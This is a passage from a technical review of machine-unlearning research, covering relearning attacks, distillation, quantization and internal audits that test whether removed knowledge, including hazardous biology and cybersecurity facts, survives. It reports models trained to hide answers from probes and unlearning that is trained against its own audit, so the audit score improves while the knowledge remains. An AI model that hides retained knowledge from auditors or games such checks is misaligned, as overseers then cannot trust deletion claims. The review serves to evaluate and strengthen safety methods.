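Retraining on T may expose the hidden facts in V but can't teach them, since knowing that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model date the release of Pac-Man. Because the facts in T and V are independent, the tester can also retrain at length. If the facts overlapped, the tester would have to keep the retraining set small to avoid leaking answers, and a small set might not recover anything.

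Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They assembled three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training: the years of major 20th-century events, questions from a general knowledge benchmark, and questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They cut the hazardous set from 3,260 questions to 785 by removing near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill. Each set had five parts of 157 questions, with four parts in T (628 questions) and one in V (157).

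They unlearned the facts as plain sentences, using gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, and then retrained and tested with four-option questions. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. The measure is

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

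Retraining the original model as well gives a comparison, so gains from practice with the question format don't count as recovery. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of pretrained knowledge. Harsher unlearning made little difference. On the historical years, retraining still brought back most of the answers even when RMU was strong enough to lower retain accuracy to 25%.

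The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery, because a guess is right one time in four. If the original model scores 80%, a model that had lost everything would still have a rate of 31% from guessing. A rate of 88% means a score of 70.4%, and subtracting the 25 points for guessing from both scores lowers the rate to about 83%. Deeb and Roger also chose the best learning rate and stopping point using V, which raises the figures a little, and they put the sampling error at up to 5.5 points either way. These effects are far too small to explain the recovery.

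### Why facts added by fine-tuning behaved differently

The fourth set of facts was random birth years for random names, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. RMU again only hid them, but after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%.

A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after the same retraining. If the original model gets nearly all of them right, a rate of 35% is barely above that baseline.

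Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) offers some support from models that handle images as well as text. It compares real faces and landmarks, which the models learned in pretraining, with invented identities and landmarks, which they learned in fine-tuning. During unlearning, accuracy collapsed much more quickly on the fine-tuned items. The paper attributes this to fine-tuned facts being fairly isolated, so that unlearning can reverse the fine-tuning, while pretrained facts are connected to other knowledge. This is evidence that the two kinds of fact differ, but only indirect evidence about recovery, because the speed of the collapse doesn't show how much knowledge remains afterwards.

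The birthday result is weak evidence for a general rule about fine-tuned facts because it comes from one dataset and was sensitive to a few repeated names. In an earlier version of the study, those names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the answers. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery after gradient difference and wrong-answer training disappeared.

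If the rule holds, testing on invented facts may make an unlearning method look better than it is. Deeb and Roger recommend pretrained knowledge for that reason, but only invented facts are certain to be independent. To test on facts that are both independent and pretrained, testers could include invented facts in a model's original training, as Zheng and colleagues did with their biographies, and then try to unlearn them.

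### What a failed recovery leaves open

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were deleted. Deeb and Roger point out that if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, recovering the facts in T might not help recover those in V.

The researchers also tried to build a hard case, in which a model hides particular facts without losing them. They taught a model random birthdays while keeping the upper half of its layers frozen, until it got 98% right. Then they froze the lower half, where the model had learned the facts, and unlearned some of the birthdays. They used other birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. After many attempts, the model got 35% of the forget set and 82% of the retain set right. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the forget set to 83%. This is a useful check on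 the method because the researchers knew in advance that the facts were still there, but it covers only one way of hiding facts selectively.

The format of the retraining data can also affect the result. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that relearning worked much better or worse depending on whether the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data, even when both contained the same information. A tester who uses the wrong format could therefore report a deletion that never took place. The paper also raises the concern that retraining may add information about the forget set to the model, which could make deleted content appear to have survived. Retraining on facts independent of the ones being tested avoids this problem, but only to the extent that the facts are independent.

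Recovery tests can give conflicting results for the same model. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes small edits that stop a model from completing a secret it had memorized. Training on the secret itself brought it back in one to three steps, but after fifty steps of training on background text from the same field, the secret's probability was still below 0.3%. The quick return alone isn't conclusive, since that training supplied the answer. However, a probe could still read the secret perfectly from the edited model's internal states, so someone who ran only the background test would have wrongly concluded that the secret was gone. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) also found that a range of unlearning methods held up better against training on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics problems, than against relearning in the same domain.

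Probes can also fail to detect knowledge that a model retains. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes reach only low accuracy on models altered by RMU, although suitable prompts still extract the knowledge from these models.

### Does less damage make unlearning last?

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) disputes the view that current methods are bound to fail. Its researchers did 50 unlearning runs and applied the same fine-tuning attack after each. Unlearning done before a run began to disrupt general performance survived the attack, but the attack usually reversed any later unlearning. Robustness could collapse with as little as 0.1% disruption on the retain set. The researchers think this explains why Deeb and Roger, who allowed 5% disruption, observed near-zero robustness.

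The pattern makes sense because, if part of the drop on the forget set comes from general damage, any training that repairs the model will also raise the forget-set score. But the comparison is loose, because the 5% limit applied to retain accuracy, while the CIR paper treats it as a limit on retain loss. The researchers also found their threshold by trial and error, as the highest one at which the pattern held in these runs. The hypothesis needs a direct test that unlearns pretrained facts with almost no disruption, retrains on T and measures accuracy on V.

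*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to every saved stage of two unlearning runs, one with the paper's own technique added and one without. At stages where the two models had nearly the same accuracy on the forget set and similar error on ordinary text, the one trained with the technique had consistently lower held-out accuracy after retraining, on both the historical years and the hazardous questions. This is evidence that some unlearning methods are shallower than others, and that accuracy on the forget set can't be used to rank them by depth.

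### Copying a model that never learned

Unlearned models may recover because gradient difference and RMU are too crude to produce exactly the right outputs. If so, a method that did produce them would succeed. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving a model exactly the right outputs to imitate.

In the language setting, one model with 100 million weights was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. In the arithmetic setting, one model with 300 million weights was trained on all four operations, mixed with English text, and another was trained without multiplication or division. The models trained without the unwanted ability are called oracles, because each is what perfect unlearning should produce.

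Next they trained the model that had both abilities to copy the oracle's predictions on both kinds of data, until the difference between the two models' predictions was close to zero. They trained a network with random weights the same way. Including the oracle, they now had three models with nearly identical outputs. Finally they trained all three on the unwanted material for 500 steps, at ten different learning rates, and recorded the fastest relearning at each point.

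The model previously trained on Korean, or on multiplication and division, relearned that material much faster than the oracle learned it. The copy that started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's pace. This held in both settings and at every learning rate. Traces of Korean in the oracle's predictions can't explain the difference, because the copy that started from random weights would have picked them up too. The difference must therefore come from the starting weights.

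These results are relearning savings, so they can't show that any particular Korean word was still stored. The faster model had also received more training in total, which may have helped it learn anything faster. Testing a fourth model that started as an English-only network and received the same amount of further training would have measured that effect. But this general benefit is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

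Outputs may also match only on the questions the developer tested. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with one that had never learned the facts. Many matched it well on the wordings used in training. On new wordings of the same facts, their loss averaged 2.82 nats below that of the never-taught model, meaning they gave the facts about 17 times the probability it did. Methods that changed the training loss suppressed little beyond the wordings they had trained on, and between 77% and 87% of their models failed the test with new wordings. The effects of methods that directly edited the weights carried over to new wordings, but these methods damaged performance on the retain set.

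### Distillation into a fresh network

If the starting weights are the problem, a developer can discard them. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues applied gradient difference, entropy maximization or RMU to a model to make it unlearn, then distilled that model into a network with random weights. The student is trained only on the teacher's predictions, so distillation can't transfer an ability that remains in the teacher's weights but never affects its outputs.

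The students relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The unlearning step also needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training corpus, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

A distilled student can be no better than its teacher. In arithmetic, entropy maximization left the teacher with about 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from that teacher was clearly less resistant to relearning.

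Starting from random weights means paying for most of a training run again. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the old weights without discarding them entirely, a method they call UNDO. The student starts from

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to remove and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, the student keeps 40% of each old weight and adds 6% of a random one. Distillation then continues until the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set.

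More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but required more computation. For Korean, the trade-off was roughly linear, and even an α of 0.2 helped. For arithmetic, there was little benefit until α reached about 0.55. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. The strength of the noise mattered much less than α, so the benefit seems to come from weakening the old weights and rebuilding rather than from the randomness itself. Two other methods designed to resist relearning, one of which adds noise to internal states, worked well at first but failed under longer retraining.

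The results were weaker on a model that somebody might actually use. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. It relearned more slowly than with unlearning alone, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.9% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. They could afford only an α of 0.25. After distillation from more heavily damaged weights, general knowledge didn't come back:

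| α | General knowledge score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The last figure is what guessing would give on a four-option test. Lee and colleagues blame insufficient training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion used to train Gemma. The small models had needed 20% to 35% of their corpus at an α of 0.6. The same share for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. They expect large developers to have enough computation and data for this, which is plausible but untested. For a developer who already plans to distil a model to make it cheaper to run, unlearning first adds little to the cost.

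### Reversible and irreversible collapse

Heavier unlearning might destroy content without any distillation, though with side effects. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* looks for the point where this happens. It classifies outcomes by whether retraining restores performance on the forget set and whether performance on the retain set also collapsed. Developers want a permanent loss of performance on the forget set with no general damage.

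The main experiments used Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, and scientific abstracts and computer code as the material to forget. A mathematics task on Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. After a single unlearning request, the accuracy that Yi-6B lost mostly came back with retraining. The researchers then sent 100 requests in succession, using gradient ascent (gradient difference without the retain term), and retrained on everything they had asked the model to forget. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set:

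| Learning rate during unlearning | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, retrained | Internal shift after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 133.2 |

Before retraining, a developer would have called all three models ruined. After retraining, two recovered completely and the third hardly at all. The retraining data contained the forget set, so some of the recovery in the forget-set score could come from relearning. The retain-set score is more informative because it recovered without any retraining on the retain set.

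The irreversible loss came with general damage. The model in the bottom row also scored zero on school mathematics, so it would have little practical use. Other methods caused damage at the high learning rate that retraining could partly reverse. For example, retraining after RMU raised the forget set score from 2.3% to 45.5% and the retain set score from 5.1% to 56.8%.

The researchers also compared ways of reversing the damage to a Yi-6B model whose forget-set accuracy was zero. Rewording the prompts, adding a standard jailbreak text, showing the model five examples and storing the weights at lower precision all left accuracy at 0.03% or less. Retraining on the forget set raised it to 78.2%. Changing the prompt can get an answer from a model that still works, but this model had broken down altogether.

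Retraining on unrelated text worked surprisingly well. With as much text as the forget set contained, it raised the same model's score from zero to 65.7%, and retain-set data raised it to 75.9%. Neither source contained the forgotten abstracts, so the model can't have learned them again. But much of the score may reflect a general ability to predict English and code, which a model that had never seen the abstracts would also have. The study had no such model for comparison because retraining one of this size from scratch was too expensive. Its results are therefore strong evidence that general ability survived the collapse, but weaker evidence that knowledge of particular documents did.

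### Can internal changes predict recovery?

The last column of the table shows how far the typical activation moved along the two directions in which the original activations varied most, averaged over all layers. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* also measures whether each layer's main direction has turned, how well the old and new activations match overall, and how strongly the predictions depend on each weight. Within one model and one method, a large shift in these measures after unlearning was followed by a failure to recover, which a test score near zero could not have predicted.

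The size of the shift can't be compared directly across models. In the study's further experiments, Qwen3-14B had a shift of 40.4, and retraining raised its forget-set accuracy from 48.4% to 77.0%, about its original level. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, altered by a different method, had a shift of only 1.3, and retraining raised its accuracy from 20.6% to no more than 43.6%. A developer would therefore have to calibrate the measure on each model by retraining some copies. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that the total distance from the original weights reflects only the size of the change, and that resistance to relearning depends on whether the change is concentrated in weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set.

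One method in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* seemed to produce a lasting loss without a general collapse. It changes only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. Forget-set accuracy fell to 37.8%, and retraining on retain-set data raised it only to 46.9%. In another run, accuracy fell to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%.

The run with retain-set data is weak evidence because it used only half as much data as the forget set contains. The fully recoverable Yi-6B model would have looked damaged with a similar amount, since it had regained only 45.2% when the retain-set data amounted to 60% of the forget set. The run with unrelated data is more convincing because the model gained fewer than 4 points, while the recoverable model gained 39 from 60% of the full amount of such data. However, neither run used any items from the forget set, and a tenth of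 that set was enough to restore performance in the main experiments. Unlearning also lowered performance on the retain set by 10 to 14 points, so the loss was less targeted than the label "non-catastrophic" suggests.

### Image models with a retrained reference

Small image models take little enough compute to retrain without the forgotten data, and the retrained model serves as a reference that the large language models lack. Results with these small models are mixed.

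*UNO* (2025) tested unlearning in image-generating models. After 50 steps of relearning, it compared how often the unlearned models and a retrained model produced the forgotten kind of image. On photographs of faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one, so some of the forgotten content had survived. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less, which suggests that unlearning had made these models resistant to training rather than deleted more content.

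In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) asked whether an image classifier could relearn a forgotten category without training on real pictures. They adjusted only the output layer, using artificial points in the classifier's feature space, and then tested it on real pictures. The category was recoverable after several leading unlearning methods. But features learned from other categories can also help a classifier recognize the forgotten one, as Hess and colleagues found with probes, so Dehghani and colleagues subtracted the score of a classifier retrained without the category from each method's score. Only some of the methods still scored above that baseline.

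Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested whether a forgotten category could be recovered without changing the model's weights. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, to find the features tied to that category, then strengthened those features while the model was running. If the model recovers the category, unlearning had only suppressed it. They found retained information that output scores did not reveal, and they recommend checking internal representations wherever privacy is at stake.

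## Audits of unlearned models and what a deletion claim must show

Reading a model's internal states is quicker than retraining it, but it is useful only if the readings agree with what retraining recovers. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested this agreement on 398 public models produced by eight unlearning methods. The models come from *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark whose developers released every model they evaluated. Each model had been trained on TOFU, a standard set of questions and answers about fictional authors, and had then unlearned a tenth of the set.

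### Finding a name the model does not give

At each position in a text, a Transformer's output weights turn the final internal state into a score for every token. An auditor can apply the output weights to a middle layer instead, to see which tokens the model is already favouring there. This shortcut assumes that middle and final layers use the same coordinates, and unlearning may break that assumption. Song and colleagues therefore translate the middle state first, with a tool called the Jacobian lens:

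scores = W · Norm(J h)

Here h is the state in a middle layer and W the output weights. J is a matrix that describes how, averaged over ordinary text, a small change in h alters the state near the output. Norm is the model's usual rescaling before the output.

Each audit question points to an author the model was meant to forget, without naming them. If the unlearned model gives the name anyway, Song and colleagues drop the question, since ordinary tests already catch these cases. For the remaining questions, they search a band of middle-to-late layers and count the author as accessible if any piece of the name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any layer and position they check.

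Some names will appear there by chance, so they scale the result using two other models. One is the original model before unlearning, and the other is a reference that never saw the forgotten authors. With A as the share of questions on which the name is accessible,

Access score = (A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference)

Suppose 200 questions remain. The name is accessible on 130 of them in the original model, 30 in the reference and 99 in the unlearned model. The score is (99 − 30)/(130 − 30), or 0.69. A score of 1 means the name is as accessible as it was before unlearning, and 0 means it is no more accessible than in a model that never learned it.

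The main score covers the author's name, not facts about the author. A model could still connect a description with a name even if it had lost the author's birthplace. Song and colleagues also computed a broader score that includes words from the answers.

### Results for the 398 models

In 85% of the models, the names were more accessible than in the never-trained reference. The difference was statistically significant for 73%, after correction for the number of models tested. The median score was 0.69, so the typical model had closed less than a third of the gap between the original and the reference.

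| Method | What the training does | Models above the reference | Significantly above | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | Teaches "I don't know" replies | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| RMU | Pushes internal states towards a random direction | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| UNDIAL | Imitates the model's own predictions after adjusting their scores | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| AltPO | Rewards plausible alternative answers | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
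| GradDiff | Raises error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | Simplified form of NPO | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
| IdkDPO | Rewards "I don't know" over the old answer | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
| NPO | Makes old answers less likely than in the original model | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |

The score of 1.00 for IdkNLL makes sense, because a model can learn to reply "I don't know" without changing anything else. Scores also varied widely among models made by the same method, so the settings of a run matter as well as the method. A good score for one model is therefore weak evidence about the others.

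The readings don't seem to be an artefact of the lens. The signal was absent for similar authors that the models had never seen, and it persisted when Song and colleagues refitted the lens after unlearning. It also agreed fairly well with a quite different measurement, by Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They run the original model on a question and its answer, but replace its state at one layer with the state from another model. If the replacement comes from a never-trained reference, the log-probability of the right answer falls by some amount D_ref. If it comes from the unlearned model, it falls by D_unl. The erasure at that layer is

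D_unl / D_ref

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the falls are 0.5 and 2.0, the layer has lost a quarter of what the reference lacks. Averaging over the layers that matter, with more weight on those where D_ref is large, gives a depth score, where 1 means complete erasure. Lee, Kim and Jo tried it on models that had missed half of the forget set in training, and the score came out between 0.46 and 0.50. Across the public models, the rank correlation between depth and access was −0.72.

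### Why the score forecasts recovery for a model but not for a fact

Song and colleagues then retrained a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They counted an answer as revived if its overlap with the correct text rose from below half of the original model's score to at least half. They also retrained the never-trained reference in the same way and subtracted its revival rate from theirs.

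The reported correlations are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when the order is the same. Models with higher access scores tended to recover in fewer steps (−0.70) and to recover more of the held-out answers (0.35). The correlation with held-out answers was 0.33 after controlling for how well each model had forgotten and how useful it remained, and 0.45 when models were compared only within the same method. It rose to 0.71 with the wider access score, which includes words from the answers.

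However, the correlation was only 0.18 among models that had passed the standard forgetting test. The forecast is therefore weakest for the models a developer might release, which are the ones for which it would be most useful.

The score barely predicted which individual facts would return after retraining. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, it ranked the pair correctly 50.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. The answer's probability before retraining did slightly better, at 58.2%.

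Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly disables a retrieval route that all the facts share. Retraining on a few authors reopens the route for all the authors, and the details of that retraining determine which answers come back first. This fits Palit and colleagues' finding that a common shift hid thousands of facts at once and that a single correction could remove it. The access score would then measure a property of the whole model, namely how far it has moved from the shared route.

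Another possible explanation is simply that the measurement is noisy for a single fact, and averaging over many facts removes the noise. Repeating the retraining with different authors and random seeds would help distinguish the two explanations. If different facts returned each time, then which facts return would depend on the retraining. If the same facts kept returning, they must differ from the others in some way inside the model that the score doesn't measure.

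### Training against the audit

If high access goes with easy recovery, it is tempting to add the audit to the training objective and push access down. Song and colleagues tried this with three strengths of penalty and three random seeds for each:

| Model | Access score | Depth score | Answers revived by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
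| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| GradDiff, chosen for high depth | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| GradDiff, chosen for low depth | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |

The penalty lowered the access score, but depth hardly changed and more answers came back. The penalty rewards only changes that push the names out of the lens's top ten. Moving the information into directions the lens reads poorly does this as well as deleting it, and probably requires a smaller change to the weights. A low score therefore can't be interpreted the same way in a model trained against the score as in one that wasn't.

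The experiment shows that a developer can improve the audit result without improving the deletion. It doesn't establish that penalizing access always makes recovery easier, because the effect on the score was modest and the penalty also lowered general performance from 0.53 to 0.47.

### Two audits of image classifiers

Jang and Lee's restoration test covered 12 methods, and its results depend heavily on a control. They took a vision transformer trained on a large, general image collection, fine-tuned it on ten categories and made it unlearn one of them. They then ran the original and unlearned models on the same image and moved selected features of the unlearned model towards, and well past, their values in the original.

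For birds in CIFAR-10, two of the methods went from 0% accuracy to 100%. But the control, which Jang and Lee retrained from the general model without birds in the fine-tuning data, went from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. They reasonably take this as evidence that features from the general training persist, but it also means that a high restoration rate can't show that anything from the forget set has survived. The test also copies in features from a model that recognizes birds, so part of the information comes from that model.

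One method, EU-K, resets some of the model's layers. Its restored accuracy was 0% at every layer tested on both image datasets, which Jang and Lee call effective deletion. But a reset could also produce this result if earlier layers still compute bird features and the later layers can no longer use them. Fitting a linear probe below the reset layers would check this.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) built a better reference by retraining ten classifiers from scratch without the forgotten category, each with a different random seed, and measuring how much they differed from one another. An unlearned model counts as inconsistent with retraining if at least 95% of resampled comparisons put it outside that range. On CIFAR-10, models from all seven unlearning methods fell outside the range on all six measures, except that one method's results were inconclusive on two. An eleventh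 retrained model, held back as a check, did not fall outside the range on any measure, though its result on one was inconclusive.

Falling outside the range shows that a model differs from a retrained one, which isn't the same as retaining the category. Yong and colleagues therefore also retrained models on just five pictures from the forgotten category, until they recognized 90% of new ones:

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on the other categories |
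|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the category | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | Not reached | Not applicable |

The results for SSD and POUR-D are good evidence of relearning savings, because both relearned the category faster than any retrained model and stayed much more accurate on the other categories. SCRUB got every other category wrong, so it may have seemed to relearn fastest only because it gave the same answer to every input.

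Of these four methods, Amnesiac produced features for the forgotten pictures that were least like a retrained model's. They scored 0.09 on a scale where 1 is a match, while retrained models scored 0.78 to 0.84 against each other. Yet Amnesiac never recovered, so distance from a retrained model is a poor guide to how much information is left. Since most of the retrained models did reach 90%, Amnesiac may have become hard to train rather than unusually free of information about the pictures.

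### How rounding can undo unlearning

Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits so that it needs less memory, a process called quantization. In a simple version, each weight w becomes

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), with Δ = w_max / (2^(N − 1) − 1)

where N is the number of bits, w_max is the largest absolute weight in the block and Δ is the gap between allowed values.

With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.7, the rounding step Δ is 0.7/7, or 0.1. Suppose unlearning moved a weight by 0.02, from 0.22 to 0.24. Both values round to 0.2, so rounding cancels the update. If the weight had started at 0.24, the same update would have taken it to 0.26, which rounds to 0.3. The chance that an update smaller than a step changes the rounded weight is about the update's size divided by Δ, here one in five, and when the rounded weight does change, it moves by a full step.

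In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how much unlearning changed the weights of a 7-billion-weight model. The average change was about 0.00003, while the step between adjacent 4-bit values was 0.268. The chance that a weight rounds to a different value is roughly the change divided by the step, so only about one weight in 9,000 should do so. They found that at least 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as in the original model.

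Counting unchanged weights can exaggerate how much quantization damages unlearning. At 8 bits, about 99% of the weights were also unchanged after unlearning, but Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that forgetting stays close to its full-precision level. The few weights that cross a rounding boundary move by a whole quantization step, which on average makes up for the updates lost to rounding. At 4 bits these jumps are rarer and larger, so they act more like noise than like the original update.

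The effect on forgotten text can be dramatic. Wang, Deng and colleagues gave models the opening of passages from the Harry Potter books and scored the overlap between each continuation and the real one:

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions | 13.0 | 75.6 |
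| NPO with the same penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 |

At full precision, both unlearned models looked slightly better than the retrained one. After rounding, they reproduced most of what the original did. Rounding can't teach a model a passage from Harry Potter, and it didn't raise the retrained model's score, so the passages must still have been in the unlearned models' weights. This is very strong evidence of access loss. It also means that someone could recover the passages unintentionally by rounding the weights to make the file smaller.

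### Methods that try to survive rounding

Barros (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, makes fewer but larger changes by putting the whole unlearning update into a small adapter. With the model quantized to 4 bits, this brought one measure of privacy leakage from −25.7 to −5.9, where 0 is ideal, while measured memory of the forgotten books stayed near zero.

Wang, Deng and colleagues instead simulate rounding during unlearning for the most sensitive weights, about 0.1% of the total, and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. On a set of news articles, a 4-bit model altered by gradient ascent with the usual penalty scored 50.9 on questions about the forgotten articles. Their method lowered this to 33.0, and an earlier method, SURE, lowered it to 34.6. A retrained model scored 36.0 at 4 bits, so both methods did as well as retraining on this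 measure. Both did worse than retraining on questions about retained articles, where their method scored 38.9 and SURE 32.5, against 46.5 for the retrained model.

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, tested seven methods after quantizing the models to 4 bits. Overlap with the Harry Potter passages rose from 0 to 71.3 for SimNPO and from 0 to 49.2 for NPO with a penalty. It stayed at about 0.9 for their own method, which also trains an adapter. Gradient ascent stayed at zero, but that model also scored zero on everything it should have kept. For RMU, which alters internal representations, overlap fell from 11.1 to 8.4. *KUDA* (2026), which describes another method of this kind, likewise reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits.

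Mishra and Mehreen tried to force larger changes in the weights by adding a term to the training objective that pushes the model's output scores away from their old values, but this fix didn't work. Their 4-bit model scored 49.5 on questions about forgotten news without the term, and between 47 and 53 in most settings with it. The original model scored 54.4 at the same precision. A large change in the outputs evidently doesn't require a large change in any one weight.

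Surviving rounding is also a much weaker property than deletion. RMU survives it here but failed Deeb and Roger's retraining test.

### Why two readouts disagree about RMU

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) reaches a very different conclusion about RMU than the median access score of 0.88 suggests. The method adapts a forensic test that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. Dingeto gives a model a multiple-choice question and records its internal state at the end of each option. Using questions the model is known to answer correctly, Dingeto computes the average difference between the states for right and wrong options. For a new question, the option whose state lies furthest in the direction of that difference is the one the model "recognizes".

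When models had learned to hide answers, this readout still picked the right answer 85% to 93% of the time in most tests. After RMU removed hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 9B, its accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. On a Qwen model, RMU and NPO both lowered it to about the same level. Dingeto therefore classes both methods as erasure.

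The disagreement is partly over what counts as erased. Dingeto calls knowledge erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed, and accepts that light fine-tuning may restore some of it. Much of what counts as erased under this definition is still access loss. RMU may not meet even this definition, because Deeb and Roger note that suitable prompts can extract knowledge from RMU models. But definitions can't explain why the two audits got different readings, since both examined internal states without changing any weights.

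The material and the settings probably explain more. RMU was developed to remove hazardous knowledge that models pick up in their original training, whereas Song and colleagues audited models that had learned about invented authors through fine-tuning. RMU sometimes has very little effect on answers about such authors. When Di Gennaro and colleagues applied it to a Llama 2 model, the answers it was meant to remove still had a probability of about 0.90, compared with 0.99 in the original model and 0.15 in a retrained one. The strength of the run also matters. In Song and colleagues' audit, retraining revived none of the answers in a group of RMU models with an access score of 0.05, but 69.5% in a group with a score of 0.59. They don't report either group's general performance, so RMU may have done wider damage to the models in the first group. Their 0.88 is a median over many such settings,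 while Dingeto's clearest result comes from a single run.

The measurement methods also differ. Dingeto looks for a particular direction in the model's internal states, but RMU scrambles those states, and Dingeto acknowledges that the readout works only on intact representations. Patching has a similar weakness, because the original model may fail to extract the answer from a scrambled state that still contains it. The access score has a looser requirement, since it needs only one piece of a name at any of the layers and positions it covers.

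The settings are the best-supported explanation, since they alone moved the access score of RMU models by more than half the scale. But nobody has applied both readouts to the same models. A study could do this at several strengths of RMU, then retrain the models on half the facts and test them on the rest. This would show which readout predicts recovery.

### What a deletion claim should state

The claim "the model has forgotten X" is too vague to test. A testable claim should describe the deleted information in enough detail that someone else could write new questions about it. It should also specify which form of the model it covers, because a claim that holds at full precision may fail once the model is quantized to 4 bits.

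A deletion claim also needs a reference model that was never trained on the deleted data, and preferably several. Yong and colleagues retrained ten classifiers identically except for the seed and got a range of results, so a single reference could have come from either end of that range. For a large language model, retraining even once may cost too much. Developers can instead use comparable facts that the model never saw, or test the same unlearning method on a smaller model that they can afford to retrain. Both alternatives provide weaker evidence, and developers should state which they used.

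The recovery tests should include reworded prompts, rounding, and retraining with held-out facts, each with a stated budget. In the five-picture test, stopping after 10 passes would have cleared both SSD and POUR-D, stopping after 20 would have caught only POUR-D, and catching every SSD run took 35. Testing should therefore continue at least until the reference itself begins to recover, and any claim based on a shorter test should be labeled as such. An audit that the developers used during training should not count as a test. Dingeto makes the same point as Song and colleagues, using a model trained to defeat the recognition readout. The readout fell to the level for unknown questions, but the model could still answer 71% of the time when triggered.

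An audit should report performance on retained material alongside every recovery figure, because a model too damaged to answer anything would also pass a test of forgetting. For example, plain gradient ascent at 4 bits scores zero on both the forgotten and the retained material, so its zero on the forgotten material is not evidence of selective deletion.

If a tester tries n independent facts and recovers none, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Recovering none of 300 facts is therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, or 500 facts in a forget set of 50,000. This bound covers only sampling error, not the effect of using a different attack or running the same unlearning method again. Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude from their privacy measures that current approximate methods shouldn't be read as giving guarantees that hold across random seeds.

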